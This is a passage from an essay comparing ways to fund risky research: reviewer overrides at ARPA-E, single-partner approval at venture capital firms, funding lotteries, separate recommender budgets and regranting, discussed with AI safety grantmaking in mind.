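Wang accepts that a rule with no advantage on average could still have one among the very best papers, but nobody has shown that it does. A funder with money for extra grants could simply fund the next proposals on its existing ranked list. Until there is better evidence on rare successes, a trial of golden tickets should compare them with this alternative. Villum could supply some of that evidence by following up its unfunded applicants.

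### Energy officials who overrule their reviewers

Outside experts review each full proposal to ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, but a single programme director chooses which to recommend. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares these choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

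Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of that period, 55% had average scores too low to have won if ARPA-E had funded proposals in order of average score. The figure would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those that divided reviewers. They seem to have been looking for at least one strong supporter among the reviewers, because a high top score helped a proposal and a very low score did not clearly hurt it. They also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative".

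Directors also did this for reasons other than boldness. An outside reviewer typically saw only a few proposals, while the director saw all of them and could fund several different approaches to the same problem. After choosing three good battery designs, a director might therefore pass over a fourth for a weaker proposal that tried something else, without disagreeing with any reviewer.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and early commercial progress, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Goldstein and Kearney's estimate allows for low-scoring projects being anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to publish to 9 points more likely. Projects whose lowest score fell below the cut-off were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. This may mean that detractors sometimes notice real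 problems, but one such result among 15 comparisons could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have done, and it may take decades to find out whether the technologies succeed.

A programme director risks much more blame for a failed project than a panel member does. If the director funded it against reviewers' advice, the file contains the experts' critical reviews, and everyone at the agency knows who overruled them. ARPA-E's directors took that risk in about half of their choices, but the staff of NSF's older high-risk programme left most of their money unspent.

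Goldstein and Kearney think directors have no career reason to avoid risk because they serve three-year terms, but their study doesn't test this, and the National Academies point out that the terms are renewable. The agency's culture may matter more, since staff told Goldstein and Kearney that it pushed directors to take risks. In that culture, a director who never overruled reviewers might look weak. Directors also have to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations, so they can admit a mistake before it becomes expensive.

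### When one partner can approve a deal

Venture capital firms use a similar rule for their riskiest investments. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let one partner approve a deal whatever the others thought, and another 30% allowed it unless someone vetoed the deal. Only 20% let one partner decide at the next stage, and fewer still for mature companies. Most of these firms invest at several stages, so the same partners changed their rule as the companies became less uncertain.

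The firms said they did this to catch outliers, according to *Catching outliers*, the version of the paper that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024. Malenko and colleagues show when that makes sense. Suppose a start-up has five important qualities, a different partner judges each one, and each has a 1% chance of being extraordinary. The chance that at least one is extraordinary is 4.9%, while the chance that three or more are is about 1 in 100,000. A firm that needs three partners to be amazed will almost never invest. If quality instead follows something like a bell curve, with few extreme values, the best companies are usually good in most respects, so a majority vote works better.

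Malenko and colleagues give a numerical example of a fund with five partners that makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost is 55.7% if one partner can approve a deal, 20.2% if a majority must agree and 15% if all five must agree. These figures come from the model, not from the firms' actual returns.

The model adds up a project's qualities, so one very strong quality can make up for several weak ones. That may suit a start-up with a brilliant product and a poor sales plan, but it suits a mathematical agenda less well, because a proof with one false step fails however good the rest is. One supporter might reasonably be enough if the other reviewers merely find an agenda strange or unlikely to work, but a reviewer who can show that it rests on an error should be able to overrule four supporters.

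The advantage also disappears if partners use their power to push pet projects, and AI safety evaluators could be tempted in the same way.

At 90% of the venture firms, one enthusiastic partner was in practice enough to get the others to agree to a seed investment, whatever the formal rule. If the deal fails, everyone at the firm presumably knows whose it was, but the colleagues who agreed to it share some of the responsibility. A foundation could copy this by asking an evaluator's colleagues to sign off on a long shot because they trust the evaluator, and to record that as their reason.

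### Lotteries above a quality bar

If a lottery picks a project that fails, nobody can be blamed for choosing it. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots in one of its schemes after reviewers remove the weaker applications. Its applicants favour the method by about two to one, according to research that Wang cites, and scientists in general dislike pure lotteries but will accept a lottery that follows a round of review.

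The case for drawing lots depends on reviewers' scores being unreliable near the funding line. Wang describes an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, which simulated the results with different reviewers. Of the 620 applications that won grants, 59% would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all applications would have won every time. A study of grants from an American heart and lung institute compared those that produced a highly cited paper with those that didn't. Panels had ranked the more successful grant higher only about 52% of the time. That study included only funded grants, though, so it couldn't test whether panels were right to reject the other applications.

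Choosing by average score beat a lottery among all of Wang's rejected papers, so scores carry some information over a wider range. A funder that draws lots only among proposals with similar scores should lose less than it would by drawing among all of them. It may lose far more if an evaluator knows something important that the scores don't capture.

Suppose ten long shots pass the quality bar. Two have an 8% chance of success and eight have a 2% chance, and success is worth 40 units. A grant chosen by lottery then does 1.28 units of good on average. An evaluator who recognises the two best proposals and funds them does 3.2 units per grant, but one who chooses the earlier example's safe grant for fear of blame does only 0.8. The lottery therefore does more good on average only if the evaluator would give in to that fear more than 80% of the time.

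Even a lottery leaves some people exposed to reputational risk. Reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw, and they may reject long shots for the usual reasons. Donors get little protection from embarrassment, because critics of a controversial grant won't care that it was chosen by chance. A lottery also can't help donors learn whom to trust, since a grant's success isn't evidence of anyone's judgement. But it does give the funder an unusually good experiment. Applicants who win the draw are on average as promising as those who lose, so comparing the two groups later would show what the money achieved.

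### Separate budgets instead of a vote

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders don't have to agree. For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the benefit would shrink as the applicant received more. The donor decides how much of the budget each recommender influences. Software then allocates each recommender's share a little at a time to whichever applicant that recommender values most, given what each applicant has already received from the others. The donor can then change the results.

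Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. Two prefer a benchmark team, and the third thinks a theory group is far better. If each gives all their money to their favourite, the benchmark team gets $200,000 and the theory group gets $100,000, whereas a majority vote could have left the theory group with nothing. The third recommender then can't give that $100,000 to anyone else on their list. A reviewer who uses a golden ticket spends the panel's money and gives up only the chance to use the ticket on another proposal.

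The weakness is that one person's share may be too small. If the theory group needs $300,000 to hire anyone, $100,000 may achieve very little. The roughly $1 million that Mowshowitz had influence over in 2024 could have paid for a small team, but not for anything like Resolution.

Lightcone Commons builds on the same technology, which its makers say has distributed over $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Its evaluators can recommend any organisation, including ones that never applied. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. This reduces the temptation to wait for someone else to pay, but it makes projects with only one supporter relatively expensive for that funder. If one funder is giving $8 million and another $2 million, the smaller funder pays $100,000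 towards a $500,000 project that both want, but the full $500,000 for a long shot that only it wants.

Separate budgets let a recommender fund a project that everyone else dislikes, but that recommender bears the blame alone if it fails. If eight recommenders backed a group that failed, none of them looks especially foolish, but if only one did, a donor who studies the recommendations can see whose judgement was at fault. The recommender's only protection is then the donor's patience.

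Regranting is a simpler version, in which selected people make grants from their own budgets without software to combine their opinions. The White House report recommends it as a way to draw on scientists' expertise, and Manifund already uses it in AI safety. When a grant fails, the regrantor has no panel to share the blame, and the donor who picked the regrantor may look careless too. But each grant is usually small, so a failure attracts little attention. Small grants also let a regrantor build a track record sooner, since someone who makes 20 grants of $20,000 builds one much faster than someone who makes a single grant of $400,000.

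The regrantors who first funded Timaeus didn't need anyone else's agreement, but small grants aren't enough for an ambitious theory group that wants to grow. It will eventually have to persuade a large funder, whose evaluators have more to lose.
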